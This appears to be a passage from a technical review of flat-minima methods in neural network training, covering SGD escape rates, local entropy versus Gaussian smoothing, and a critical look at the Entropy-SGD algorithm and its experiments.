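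Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks, including two-layer ones with ten hidden units trained on four tabular datasets. They simulated 100 escapes for each setting. The logarithm of the escape rate was linear in the batch size, in the inverse of the learning rate h and in the inverse of the sharpness, as the formula predicts. Two features weaken this evidence. In the tabular tests, they counted an escape when any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value, which can happen without crossing a saddle. They also varied the sharpness by rescaling all the weights, which for SGD is mathematically equivalent to changing the learning rate. The sharpness test therefore adds little to the learning-rate test, and neither compares two minima of the same network.

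### Objections to the diffusion picture

The most direct objection is to the approximation C ≈ H/b. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.999 between C and H in a trained digit classifier. However, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian only if the network's probabilities match those of the data. With fixed labels, the network would have to be completely certain of every training label, which requires infinite weights. Within single fully connected layers, they found that the noise variance grows as λᵖ, where λ is the curvature and p is between 1 and 2. The exponent p was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

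Setting p above 1 has two opposite effects in Xie and colleagues' general escape formula. The exponent then contains 1/λᵖ instead of 1/λ, which strengthens the preference for flat minima. But the determinants no longer cancel, and the remaining factor favours sharp minima because the noise spreads the weights more widely in steep directions. It is unclear which effect is larger when there are many steep directions.

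The link between noise and curvature seems general. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds a positive correlation between the two in image-generating models. But *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that SGD minimises the fluctuation of the gradient. For squared error, this fluctuation approximates the trace of the Hessian only if the errors in the labels are equally large in every output direction. Otherwise, SGD can end up at sharp solutions.

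*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the weights settle. Near a critical point, the variance of the weights levels off in sharp directions but keeps growing roughly in proportion to time in almost flat ones. Most directions in the digit classifier are almost flat, so a valley's share of the probability may never become well defined during training.

There may also be no barrier to cross. Xie and colleagues cite Draxler and colleagues, who found that almost flat paths connect the minima of deep networks. Even so, low-temperature Langevin dynamics moves along such a path very slowly. At β = 50,000 and h = 0.01, 78,000 steps of pure diffusion move the weights by about 0.18 in any given direction, and moving a distance of 10 would take about 250 million steps.

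### Heavy-tailed noise

Gaussian noise has to push the weights uphill through many small kicks. Heavy-tailed noise occasionally produces a kick large enough to throw them straight out of a valley, whatever the height of the barrier. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, analyse what happens when the optimiser also clips each update to a maximum length. Let J be the smallest number of clipped jumps that can carry the weights out of a valley, and suppose the probability of a kick larger than r falls like r^(−α). The escape time then grows roughly like

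(1/h)^(J(α − 1) + 1).

For α = 1.5 and h = 0.01, this is 1,000 for a valley the weights can leave in one jump, 10,000 if they need two jumps and 100,000 if they need three. The ratios increase as h shrinks, so in the limit the weights spend almost all their time in the widest valleys. Without clipping, the weights can leave any valley in a single jump, and much of the preference for wide valleys disappears. In a simulation on a one-dimensional loss with four minima, the clipped version stayed almost entirely around the two wide ones, the unclipped version kept visiting all four, and SGD with light-tailed noise got stuck.

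Whether ordinary minibatch noise is heavy-tailed is disputed. Xie and colleagues argue that earlier evidence for heavy tails came from pooling the noise of all the weights, as if every weight had the same distribution. When they looked at the variation between minibatches instead, the noise was close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16. Wang and Rhee add heavy-tailed noise deliberately, so their method does not depend on the answer. In their deep learning experiments, it found flatter minima than standard SGD. However, the theory describes the limit of very small step sizes and does not establish how small h must be for a large network.

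### Training may choose a valley early

Kramers' formula describes escape from a fixed valley, but a network's loss surface looks different early in training, when the loss is still high. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked which valley SGD was in while it trained a network on MNIST. At various points they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise and descends into the nearest valley. Later switches led to flatter valleys with lower test loss, so SGD had been moving between valleys. When the switch came after a certain time, the resulting networks all made nearly the same mistakes on the test set, which indicates that SGD had settled on one valley. In most settings, it had settled by the time the network classified every training image correctly.

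They repeated this with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, running each combination 20 times. Stronger noise delayed the freezing and led to flatter final solutions on average, but test accuracy varied only slightly. Their explanation is that barriers are low at first and grow during training, while minibatch noise weakens as the valleys flatten.

This makes the prospects for Langevin dynamics somewhat better than the table indicates, because a run may reach a wide valley before high barriers form. But the experiment used SGD on a small task. Isotropic noise does not weaken by itself as the valleys flatten, so a Langevin run needs a schedule for β to get the same effect. Langevin noise also led to sharper solutions than SGD in the experiment by Zhang, Saxe and colleagues.

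### Cyclical step sizes and replica exchange

Cyclical samplers repeatedly raise the step size and let it fall again. The large steps are meant to carry the weights into a new valley, and the sampler collects networks once the steps are small. With exact gradients this would achieve little, because a tenfold larger step reduces the number of steps to escape only tenfold and leaves exp(βΔf) unchanged. The benefit comes from minibatch noise, whose temperature rises with the step size. In Xie and colleagues' formula, raising the step size h from 0.01 to 0.1 divides the exponent by ten, so a factor of e²⁵ becomes e²·⁵. However, the high-temperature phase largely determines how often each valley appears among the samples, so those frequencies may not match the Gibbs distribution at the final temperature.

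Replica exchange keeps the correct odds by running several copies of the network at different temperatures. The hot copies cross barriers, and neighbouring copies occasionally swap weights. For a cold copy with weights w₁ at β₁ and a hotter one with weights w₂ at β₂, the probability of accepting a swap is

min(1, exp[(β₁ − β₂)(f(w₁) − f(w₂))]).

The cold copy therefore always accepts weights with a lower loss and rarely accepts much worse ones. This rule leaves the Gibbs distribution at each temperature unchanged.

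Swaps between distant temperatures are unlikely because hotter networks have a higher loss. Even with the lowest of the earlier estimates of the digit classifier's learning coefficient, κ = 1,430, a copy at β = 5,000 has an average loss about 0.26 higher than one at β = 50,000, and a typical swap between them has a probability of about e^(−11,600). Neighbouring temperatures must differ by only about 2.6% for swaps to be likely, so covering this range takes roughly 90 copies of the network, or about 360 if all directions are quadratic.

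Minibatch noise makes the swaps even harder. Between neighbours near β = 50,000, an error of 0.01 in the estimated loss difference changes the exponent by about 13. The sampler must either compute the loss on far more data before each swap or correct for the noise, and correcting for errors this large makes most swaps fail.

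## What does smoothing the loss change?

Smoothing replaces the loss at each point with a summary of the losses nearby. This raises the loss at sharp minima more than at flat ones, so even plain gradient descent on the smoothed loss can favour flat minima. Two common kinds of smoothing in deep learning are Gaussian smoothing, which averages the loss f, and local entropy, which averages exp(−βf).

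### Averaging f and averaging exp(−βf)

The Gaussian-smoothed loss is

f_σ(w) = E[f(w + σξ)],

where E is the average over the standard Gaussian noise ξ. Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, minimise this loss directly. They estimate its gradient by averaging the ordinary gradient over several random perturbations of the weights.

Local entropy is the logarithm of a normalising constant:

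F(w) = log ∫ exp(−β f(w′) − (βγ/2)‖w′ − w‖²) dw′.

The integrand, once normalised, is the local Gibbs distribution, a Gibbs distribution that a quadratic penalty holds near w. The strength of the penalty, γ, is the scope. A small γ takes in a wide neighbourhood and a large γ a narrow one. F is high where a lot of low-loss volume lies near w, so training should maximise it. Changing the sign, dividing by β and adding a constant turns it into a loss:

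f_γ(w) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β f(w + σξ))], with σ² = 1/(βγ).

High losses raise the Gaussian-smoothed loss much more than the local-entropy loss, even when both use the same random perturbations. Suppose half of the perturbations leave the loss at 0 and the other half raise it to 10. Gaussian smoothing gives 5. At β = 1,000, the local-entropy loss is only about 0.0007, because each perturbation that raises the loss to 10 contributes only exp(−10,000) to the average of exp(−β × loss), which stays at about one half. On a plateau where the loss is 0.1 everywhere, both give 0.1. The plateau therefore has a lower Gaussian-smoothed loss than the mixed neighbourhood but a higher local-entropy loss.

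Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues describe the same contrast in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (2021). Local entropy measures the size of the lowest valleys in a region, while an average over perturbations measures the region's typical height. They found that regions with high local entropy also had a low average error in both shallow and deep networks, even though the two measures could vary independently. Neighbourhoods as mixed as the one above may therefore be uncommon around trained networks.

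### Where local entropy came from

Local entropy was originally used to explain why networks with discrete weights are easier to train than theory predicted. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) studied the perceptron, a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Each of its N weights was either −1 or +1, and it had to classify αN random patterns correctly. Solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.83. According to the standard calculation, they are isolated, so moving from one to another requires flipping a number of weights proportional to N. Local search should therefore fail, but a few simple algorithms find solutions up to α ≈ 0.7.

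Baldassi and colleagues started random walks from the solutions that these algorithms found, moving only between neighbouring solutions. The walks travelled distances proportional to N, so the solutions belonged to large connected clusters. Such clusters are so rare that isolated solutions dominate the standard calculation. Baldassi and colleagues therefore weighted each solution by the number of other solutions at a given distance, raised to a power y. The new calculation predicted clusters for every α below 0.83, with cores in which almost every setting of the weights is a solution. When a second perceptron supplied the correct labels, solutions in dense regions generalised better than typical ones.

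Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues then used local entropy as an objective in *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2015), without requiring the central setting of the weights to be a solution. Maximising local entropy usually led to a solution anyway, and the search rarely got stuck. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same mixture of isolated solutions and dense regions when weights can take more than two values. According to *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021), the wide regions form where many minima merge around weights that classify the data with a large margin.

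Most of this theory concerns shallow networks and random data. In the Entropy-SGD paper, Chaudhari and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks with continuous weights, replacing the sum over discrete weight settings with the integral above.

### The penalty for sharpness

In a quadratic basin both smoothed losses have exact formulas. Take one direction with curvature λ, at a distance δ from the bottom. Gaussian smoothing averages ½λ(δ + σξ)². The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

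½λδ² + ½σ²λ.

For local entropy, the integrand is a product of two Gaussians, and completing the square gives

½ · λ/(1 + λ/γ) · δ² + (1/2β) log(1 + λ/γ).

At the minimum δ is zero and only the second terms remain. Adding them over all directions gives the smoothed heights:

- Gaussian smoothing: f_min + (σ²/2) tr H
- local entropy: f_min + (1/2β) log det(I + H/γ)

The earlier example had a sharp basin with loss 0 and curvature 100 in each of 100 directions, and a wide one with loss 0.05 and curvature 1. With γ = 1 and σ² = 1/β, smoothing gives these heights:

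| Loss | Sharp minimum | Wide minimum | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.05 | sharp |
| Local entropy, β = 1,000 | 0.231 | 0.085 | wide |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.10 | wide |
| Local entropy, β = 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.051 | sharp |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.051 | wide |

At β = 1,000, local entropy and Gaussian smoothing of matching width both favor the wide basin. Local entropy switches to the sharp basin above β ≈ 3,900, while Gaussian smoothing does so only above β ≈ 99,000.

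The smoothed loss of 5.0 assumes that the sharp basin stays quadratic far from its minimum. Gaussian perturbations with σ² = 0.001 move the 100 weights a total distance of about 0.32, whereas the local Gibbs distribution stays within about 0.03 of the minimum. If the sharp basin were a narrow hole in a plateau at loss 1, its smoothed loss would be near 1 instead of 5, still far above that of the wide basin.

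The trace grows linearly with each curvature and the log-determinant only logarithmically, so the two penalties can rank the flatness of two equally deep minima differently. Suppose one minimum has a single curvature of 40 and another has twenty curvatures of 1, with all other directions flat. Their traces are 40 and 20, so Gaussian smoothing penalizes the second minimum less. With γ = 1, their log-determinants are 3.7 and 13.9, so local entropy penalizes the first less.

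The scope γ determines which curvatures affect the local-entropy penalty. Directions much flatter than γ add almost nothing to it, which removes the Laplace approximation's extreme sensitivity to curvatures near zero. Halving all the near-zero curvatures of the digit classifier would add about 15,500 to the log mass but at most about 1 to the local entropy at γ = 1. The drawback is that local entropy at this scope is of little use for distinguishing one nearly flat direction from another. As γ shrinks towards zero, the difference in penalty between two quadratic basins approaches the difference in their width terms in the free energy, (1/2β) Σ log λᵢ.

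Chaudhari and colleagues set β to 1 in their definition because γ "affords us similar control". But the two parameters have different effects in the formula, where γ sets which curvatures count and β sets how much they count relative to the loss. At β = 1 and γ = 1, the penalties in the example would be 231 and 35, and the loss difference of 0.05 would be negligible by comparison.

### Two differential equations

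Chaudhari and colleagues showed in *Deep Relaxation* that each kind of smoothing solves a partial differential equation. Start from u = f at time t = 0 and let the loss evolve until t = 1/γ. Local entropy follows the viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equation,

∂u/∂t = −½‖∇u‖² + (1/2β) Δu,

and Gaussian smoothing follows the heat equation,

∂u/∂t = (1/2β) Δu.

The Laplacian Δu is the trace of the Hessian of u. (*Deep Relaxation* uses γ for the time t, so a large γ there means a wide neighbourhood.)

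Both equations contain the diffusion term, which raises a minimum at a rate proportional to its total curvature. In a quadratic basin with curvature λ, the heat equation leaves the curvature unchanged, so the minimum rises at a constant rate and the penalty is proportional to λ. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation has an extra term that lowers the loss wherever it slopes. This lowers the sides of the basin but not the bottom, reducing the curvature to λ/(1 + λt). The minimum therefore rises more and more slowly, for a total rise of (1/2β) log(1 + λt). The worked example in *Deep Relaxation* has log(t + 1/λ) instead, which omits a log λ term and, taken literally, would penalise flat basins more than sharp ones.

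Smoothing can also widen basins that are not quadratic. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that if the curvature along a weight never exceeds C, then after local-entropy smoothing it never exceeds C/(1 + C/γ), which is always below γ. Entropy-SGD gave a related result, but its proof assumed that no Hessian eigenvalue lies near zero, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. The bound applies only to upward curvature. Smoothing makes downward curvature stronger. With γ = 1, the digit classifier's most negative eigenvalue would go from −0.46 to about −0.85.

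### Local entropy without noise

As β grows with γ fixed, the diffusion term disappears from both equations. Gaussian smoothing of matching width then does nothing, because σ² = 1/(βγ) shrinks to zero. Local entropy becomes the Moreau envelope,

M(w) = min over w′ of [f(w′) + (γ/2)‖w′ − w‖²].

*Laplace Meets Moreau* (Tibshirani, Wu Fung and colleagues, 2024) explains this limit with Laplace's method. When β is large, the point with the smallest exponent dominates the integral. The result holds even if the loss is not convex.

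The envelope doesn't change the position or height of the lowest minimum, since moving away from it would only increase the sum of the loss and the quadratic penalty. Other minima also keep their positions and heights, unless a deeper point is close enough that the drop in loss exceeds the penalty for moving there. In the example with γ = 1, the wide minimum survives if the sharp one is more than about 0.32 away. If it is closer, the envelope slopes towards the sharp minimum and the wide one disappears. At β = 1,000, the wide basin instead absorbs the sharp one if they are within about 0.76 of each other, assuming the wide basin stays quadratic that far out.

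The penalty for sharpness therefore vanishes in this limit, although the landscape still looks much smoother. The sharp basin's curvature drops from 100 to 0.99 and the wide basin's from 1 to 0.5, but their heights are still 0 and 0.05. A smoother landscape may be easier to descend, but smoothness alone does not favor the wide basin. For local entropy, the preference for width comes entirely from the noise. Gaussian smoothing, by contrast, keeps its trace penalty at any temperature as long as σ is fixed.

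### Can Gaussian smoothing choose a wide but shallower minimum?

The Entropy-SGD paper argues that local entropy can favour a wide minimum even when it is much shallower than the global one, and that this effect "cannot be obtained by smoothing". The trace penalty shows that it can. Gaussian smoothing chooses the wide minimum whenever

(σ²/2)(tr H_sharp − tr H_wide) > f_wide − f_sharp.

In the example, any σ above about 0.0032 is enough. At β = 50,000, Gaussian smoothing has this effect, but local entropy with γ = 1 does not.

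The inequality is exact for quadratic basins. For other losses, Bruno and colleagues expand the smoothed loss as f + (σ²/2) tr H plus a remainder that depends on fourth and higher derivatives. They warn that the remainder may not be small in a network with many weights. To control it, they shrink σ as β grows. Their experiments use σ = β^(−0.275), which is about 0.05 at β = 50,000.

A weaker version of the claim is correct. Some wide minima have steep walls or narrow ridges nearby, as in the neighbourhood where half of the perturbations raised the loss to 10. Gaussian smoothing counts these high losses in full, so it may rule out such a minimum, while they barely affect local entropy.

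Chaudhari and colleagues also object that smoothing can create an artificial minimum between two sharp valleys, where the original loss is high. Gaussian smoothing can do this, but so can local entropy. For example, a loss over a single weight might have two valleys of curvature 100, at −0.02 and +0.02, which meet at a loss of 0.02. With β = 1,000 and γ = 1, both smoothed losses have their only minimum at 0. Gaussian smoothing merges two such valleys if they are less than about 0.079 apart, and local entropy merges them if they are less than about 0.064 apart. The artificial minimum disappears entirely only in the Moreau limit.

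### Sampling from a smoothed distribution

These comparisons all concern the heights of minima, which matter for descending the smoothed loss. Sampling depends instead on the total probability of each basin, which local entropy does not change.

The definition of local entropy can be written as

exp(F(w)) = ∫ exp(−β f(w′)) · exp(−(βγ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′.

The density exp(F) is the Gibbs density convolved with a Gaussian of variance 1/(βγ), or 1/γ at β = 1. Convolving two densities gives the density of a sum of independent random variables, so sampling from exp(F) is the same as drawing weights from the Gibbs distribution and adding independent Gaussian noise. The noise spreads out each peak, but if the basins are far apart compared with the noise, a sample that starts in one basin stays near it.

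In the two-basin example at β = 1,000, the Gibbs density at the bottom of the sharp basin is about 5 × 10²¹ times that at the bottom of the wide one. After convolution with γ = 1, the wide peak is about 10⁶³ times higher than the sharp one. But the odds of a sample landing in one basin rather than the other are about the same before and after convolution. They are about 10⁷⁸ to 1 in favour of the wide basin at β = 1,000, and about 10⁹⁸⁶ to 1 in favour of the sharp basin at β = 50,000.

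This qualifies the argument for Entropy-MCMC. Li and Zhang use the smoothed density, which they describe as free of sharp modes, to guide a sampler towards flat basins. (They set β = 1 but sum the loss over the training set, which amounts to β = N here.) Their sampler draws the network's weights jointly with a second set of guiding weights, and a quadratic penalty keeps the two sets close. The guiding weights follow exp(F), but Li and Zhang's first lemma shows that the network's weights still follow the original posterior. In equilibrium, neither set gives well-separated flat basins more total probability than ordinary Langevin sampling would. Any advantage has to come from how the coupled weights move during a finite run, and Li and Zhang do argue that the guiding weights open up additional paths to flat regions.

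### Giving width more influence

Raising exp(F) to a power y above 1 makes sampling favour width more strongly. Baldassi and colleagues did this for discrete weights. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ isolated solutions and a single cluster of 10⁶ solutions, small enough to fit inside one neighbourhood. At y = 1 each solution counts equally, so the isolated solutions outweigh the cluster by 10,000 to 1. At y = 2 the cluster counts as 10¹² and outweighs the isolated solutions by 100 to 1.

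For quadratic basins, sampling from exp(yF) gives

log mass ≈ −yβ f_min − ½ Σ log λᵢ − ½(y − 1) Σ log(1 + λᵢ/γ) + a constant shared by both basins.

At y = 1 the last sum drops out, leaving the ordinary Gibbs mass. Raising y adds a penalty on curvature but also multiplies the depth term, so isolating the effect of width requires lowering β to keep yβ fixed. With yβ = 50,000 and γ = 1, the wide basin in the example becomes more probable than the sharp one once y reaches 13 (β ≈ 3,850). An ordinary Gibbs distribution at β = 3,850 would also make the wide basin more probable, but its noise would add 0.013 to the average loss, compared with about 0.002 when sampling from exp(yF).

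When y is a whole number, sampling from exp(yF) does not require computing F. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016) showed that if y copies of the network, each at inverse temperature β, are tied to a shared reference point, the reference point follows exp(yF). They tested a version of this scheme on the binary perceptron at α = 0.3, using three copies and simulated annealing, which gradually lowers the temperature. The number of steps needed to find a solution grew roughly like N^1.7 when the copies attracted each other, and exponentially when they did not. Replicated SGD applies the same idea to gradient descent.

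Gaussian smoothing changes the odds without a power y because it averages the loss before the exponential is applied. Sampling from exp(−β f_σ) multiplies the mass of a quadratic basin by exp(−(βσ²/2) tr H). In the example with β = 50,000 and σ² = 0.00002, this changes the odds from 10⁹⁸⁶ to 1 in favor of the sharp basin to about 10¹¹⁶⁴ to 1 in favor of the wide one. Bruno and colleagues propose a sampler of this kind, which runs SGLD with gradients taken at randomly perturbed weights and aims at a Gibbs distribution for the loss plus the trace penalty.

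Entropy-SGD instead maximises F, which corresponds to letting y grow without limit at fixed β. The heights of the smoothed minima then determine which minimum the method favours, and the penalty (1/2β) log det(I + H/γ) applies in full. The size of the penalty still depends on β, so the amount of noise in the inner loop determines how strongly the method can favour a wide minimum over a deeper one.

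## How does Entropy-SGD use an inner Langevin loop?

Entropy-SGD uses its inner SGLD chain to estimate the mean of the local Gibbs distribution around the current weights w. Moving w towards that mean is a step of gradient descent on the smoothed loss f_γ. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the method as "SGD-inside-SGD".

### Why the mean is enough

The derivation starts from the definition of local entropy:

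F(w) = log ∫ exp(−β f(w′) − (βγ/2)‖w′ − w‖²) dw′.

The current weights w appear only in the quadratic penalty. Differentiating the exponent with respect to w gives βγ(w′ − w), and differentiating the logarithm divides by the integral. The gradient is therefore the average of βγ(w′ − w) over the local Gibbs distribution. Writing ⟨w′⟩ for the mean of that distribution,

∇F(w) = βγ(⟨w′⟩ − w).

Since f_γ is −F/β plus a constant,

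∇f_γ(w) = γ(w − ⟨w′⟩).

The gradient doesn't depend on the spread of the distribution because the derivative of a quadratic penalty is linear in w′, and the average of a linear function depends only on the mean. With a fourth-power penalty, the gradient would also depend on third moments. Computing F would require the normalising constant, but gradient descent doesn't use the value of F.

In *Deep Relaxation*, Chaudhari and colleagues also write the gradient as

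∇f_γ(w) = ⟨∇f(w′)⟩,

the ordinary gradient averaged over the local Gibbs distribution. The two forms agree because, in equilibrium, the average pull of the penalty balances the average slope of the loss. Gaussian smoothing averages the gradient too, but without favouring nearby weights with low loss.

If two minima near w have about the same loss, the mean of the local Gibbs distribution lies closer to the wider one. For example, a loss over a single weight might have a sharp valley of curvature 100 at −0.1 and an equally deep valley of curvature 1 at 0.1. Gradient descent that starts at the bottom of the sharp valley stays there, because the gradient is zero. With β = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, the local Gibbs distribution around that point has about 89% of its probability in the wide valley. Its mean is about 0.076, so the smoothed loss slopes down towards the wide valley. A short chain that starts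 in the sharp valley would almost certainly fail to estimate this mean correctly, because it would have to cross a barrier of about 0.0165 to reach the wide valley, and the factor exp(βΔf) in Kramers' formula is about 15 million for that barrier.

### The algorithm

Let h be the step size of the inner loop and η the learning rate of the outer one. One update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Set both w′ and μ equal to w.
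2. Draw a new minibatch and compute its gradient g at w′.
3. Take an SGLD step that includes a pull back towards w: w′ ← w′ − h[g + γ(w′ − w)] + √h ε ξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise.
4. Update the running average: μ ← (1 − α)μ + αw′.
5. After L rounds of steps 2 to 4, move the weights: w ← w − ηγ(w − μ).

The last line is gradient descent on f_γ with μ in place of ⟨w′⟩. Chaudhari and colleagues prove in *Deep Relaxation* that w follows the exact gradient of f_γ if the inner variable moves infinitely fast compared with w.

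The running average gives later positions more weight because the early ones still depend heavily on the starting point. Chaudhari and colleagues set α = 0.75, so each new position makes up three quarters of the average. In *Deep Relaxation*, they instead give the old average a weight of 0.75, but describe this as equivalent to their original implementation. The choice matters for short loops, since after five steps the starting point accounts for 0.1% of μ in the first version and 24% in the second.

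Here is one outer step on the loss f(w) = ½w², starting at w = 1, with γ = 1, h = 0.1 and L = 5. The old average has a weight of 0.75. With ε = 10⁻³, the noise added at each inner step has a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, so the table omits it.

| Inner step | Gradient g | Pull γ(w′ − w) | New w′ | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.900 | −0.100 | 0.820 | 0.936 |
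| 3 | 0.820 | −0.180 | 0.756 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 0.756 | −0.244 | 0.705 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.705 | −0.295 | 0.664 | 0.799 |

With η = 1, the outer step then moves w from 1 to 0.799. The exact mean of the local Gibbs distribution is 0.5, halfway between the starting w and the minimum, because the penalty and the loss have the same curvature. Five inner steps therefore give less than half the correct gradient. Twenty would bring μ to 0.518.

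### Settings and scoping

Chaudhari and colleagues used L = 20 for images and L = 5 for text. They kept the inner step size h constant, between 0.1 and 1, even while lowering the outer learning rate. Lowering h as well made the results worse. They attribute this to poor estimates of local entropy near the end of training, when accurate estimates matter most. Both loops can use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, or Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

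The thermal noise ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. For one of the digit networks, the paper gives 10⁻³, but Chaudhari and colleagues give 10⁻⁴ in the instructions for their code. Matching √h ε to the Langevin noise √(2h/β) gives β = 2/ε², which is between 2 million and 200 million, a very low temperature. In the earlier example with 100 directions and γ = 1, local entropy stopped favouring the wide basin once β exceeded about 3,900. Minibatch noise makes the chain warmer than ε alone would.

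The scope γ usually grows during training:

γₜ = γ₀(1 + γ₁)ᵗ,

where t counts outer updates. Chaudhari and colleagues call this scoping. It gradually brings the smoothed loss closer to the original. They increased γ by 0.1% per update, and found that linear and other schedules gave similar results. With minibatches of 128, γ goes from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻³ in the five epochs of the MNIST runs, and from 0.03 to about 1.5 in the ten epochs of the run on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes.

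These values determine how close the inner loop stays to its starting point. At h = 0.1, the penalty undoes 15% of the chain's displacement per step at the end of the CIFAR-10 run, but never more than about 0.01% on MNIST, so the inner loop there is almost the same as 20 steps of ordinary SGD.

Scoping interferes with the usual practice of lowering the learning rate, because γ multiplies η in the outer update and grows while η shrinks. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore dropped γ from that line:

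w ← w − η(w − μ).

Chaudhari et al. started most runs with an outer step size of η = 1. Without momentum, this replaces the weights w with the inner loop's running average μ. If the pull toward w is weak and the gradient stays roughly constant during the loop, moving to μ after 20 inner steps covers about the same distance as 17 SGD steps with learning rate h. They attribute the feasibility of such large outer steps to averaging, which makes the local-entropy gradient less noisy than a minibatch gradient. They suggest choosing γ so that γ(w − μ) is about as large as the ordinary SGD gradient.

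### The 2016 experiments

Chaudhari and colleagues compared Entropy-SGD with SGD or Adam on five networks. Each outer update requires L gradient evaluations, so they multiplied the number of passes through the data by L to get effective epochs. The errors below are percentages of misclassified images. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a network assigns to the next word, so lower is better.

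| Network and data | Entropy-SGD | Effective epochs | Baseline | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.37 ± 0.03% | 120 | Adam, 1.39 ± 0.03% | 66 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.50 ± 0.01% | 80 | Adam, 0.51 ± 0.01% | 100 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 7.81 ± 0.09% | 160 | SGD, 7.71 ± 0.19% | 180 |
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | perplexity 77.7 ± 0.2 | 25 | SGD, 78.6 ± 0.3 | 55 |
| LSTM, *War and Peace* | 1.217 ± 0.005 | 25 | Adam, 1.226 ± 0.010 | 40 |

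The epoch counts are only a rough guide to speed. Several baselines ran longer than the table shows, so the counts seem to mark when each method reached its result. For the fully connected network, the paper describes five epochs of 20 inner steps, which comes to 100, but the table lists 120.

On images, Entropy-SGD matched the baselines but did not beat them. The MNIST experiments compared it with Adam on a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and on LeNet, a small convolutional network. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the optimizer because the runs also differed in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Adam used a dropout probability of 0.5, and Entropy-SGD used 0.15 for the fully connected network and 0.25 for LeNet. On CIFAR-10, SGD and Entropy-SGD trained the same convolutional network, All-CNN, with the same dropout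 and no data augmentation. Their results differed by 0.10 percentage points, which is less than the variation between the SGD runs.

The results on text are better. The Penn Treebank experiment used a large LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with about 66 million weights and 930,000 words of training text. Entropy-SGD reached a perplexity almost one point lower in fewer than half as many effective epochs. A second LSTM predicted *War and Peace* one character at a time, and Chaudhari and colleagues trained it with Adam on the local-entropy gradient. Training took 25 effective epochs instead of 40, but the gain in accuracy was about the size of the variation between runs. The paper reports perplexities of about 1.2 for this experiment, but these are probably average losses. A perplexity of 1.2 would mean less than 0.3 bits per character, which is implausibly low for a novel.

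Part of the speed-up may come from the learning-rate schedules. On Penn Treebank, Entropy-SGD divided its outer learning rate by ten at every epoch after the third, and the paper reports no SGD run with a similarly short schedule. Entropy-SGD also used momentum of 0.5, which Chaudhari and colleagues describe as crucial to tune, while the baseline used no momentum because it trained poorly with it. The experiments support equal accuracy on images and faster training on recurrent networks under these schedules, but later tests with matched computation are better evidence about speed.

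The experiments provide little evidence that Entropy-SGD finds flatter minima, because Chaudhari and colleagues computed Hessian spectra and Fisher estimates only for networks trained with Adam or SGD. Entropy-SGD always reached a lower training loss in their experiments, and they suggest that wide valleys lie deeper than the ones where SGD stops. But on images its error on held-out data was no lower, so the result looks more like better optimisation than better generalisation.

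SGD may already favor the regions that Entropy-SGD is meant to find. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes ordinary SGD as biased towards regions of high local entropy because its noise is stronger in steep directions. That could explain why the two methods' image results are so similar, although the effect of this noise is disputed.

### Comparison with plain SGLD

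Chaudhari and colleagues also trained two of the image networks with SGLD alone, shrinking its step size over time and searching for good settings. SGLD reached an error of 0.63% on LeNet after 300 epochs, compared with 0.50% for Entropy-SGD, and 9.89% on CIFAR-10 after 500 epochs, compared with 7.81%. For Penn Treebank, they cite other researchers' SGLD perplexity of 94.03, compared with 77.7 for Entropy-SGD.

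*Entropy-SGD: Biasing Gradient Descent Into Wide Valleys* attributes Entropy-SGD's advantage over plain SGLD to the fact that SGLD can trade loss against width only through its temperature, whereas local entropy uses the shape of the loss surface directly. The experiment does not isolate that effect, because SGD has no local-entropy objective either, and its 7.71% error on CIFAR-10 also beats SGLD by a wide margin. The comparison shows that a short SGLD chain inside an optimiser works much better than SGLD as the optimiser, but the reason could be that Entropy-SGD adds very little noise and averages its steps.

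### The smoothness and stability theorem

Chaudhari and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that Entropy-SGD generalises better than SGD. Suppose the gradient of the loss never exceeds M in length and its curvature never exceeds C in magnitude. Treating the loss near w as quadratic, they approximate the gradient of the smoothed loss as

∇f_γ(w) ≈ (I + H/γ)⁻¹ ∇f(w).

This divides the slope along an eigenvector with curvature λ by 1 + λ/γ. The Entropy-SGD paper then assumes that, for some small c > 0, the Hessian has no eigenvalue between −2γ − c and c at any point. Every divisor then has a magnitude of at least 1 + c/γ, so the paper concludes that smoothing reduces the bounds M and C to M/(1 + c/γ) and C/(1 + c/γ).

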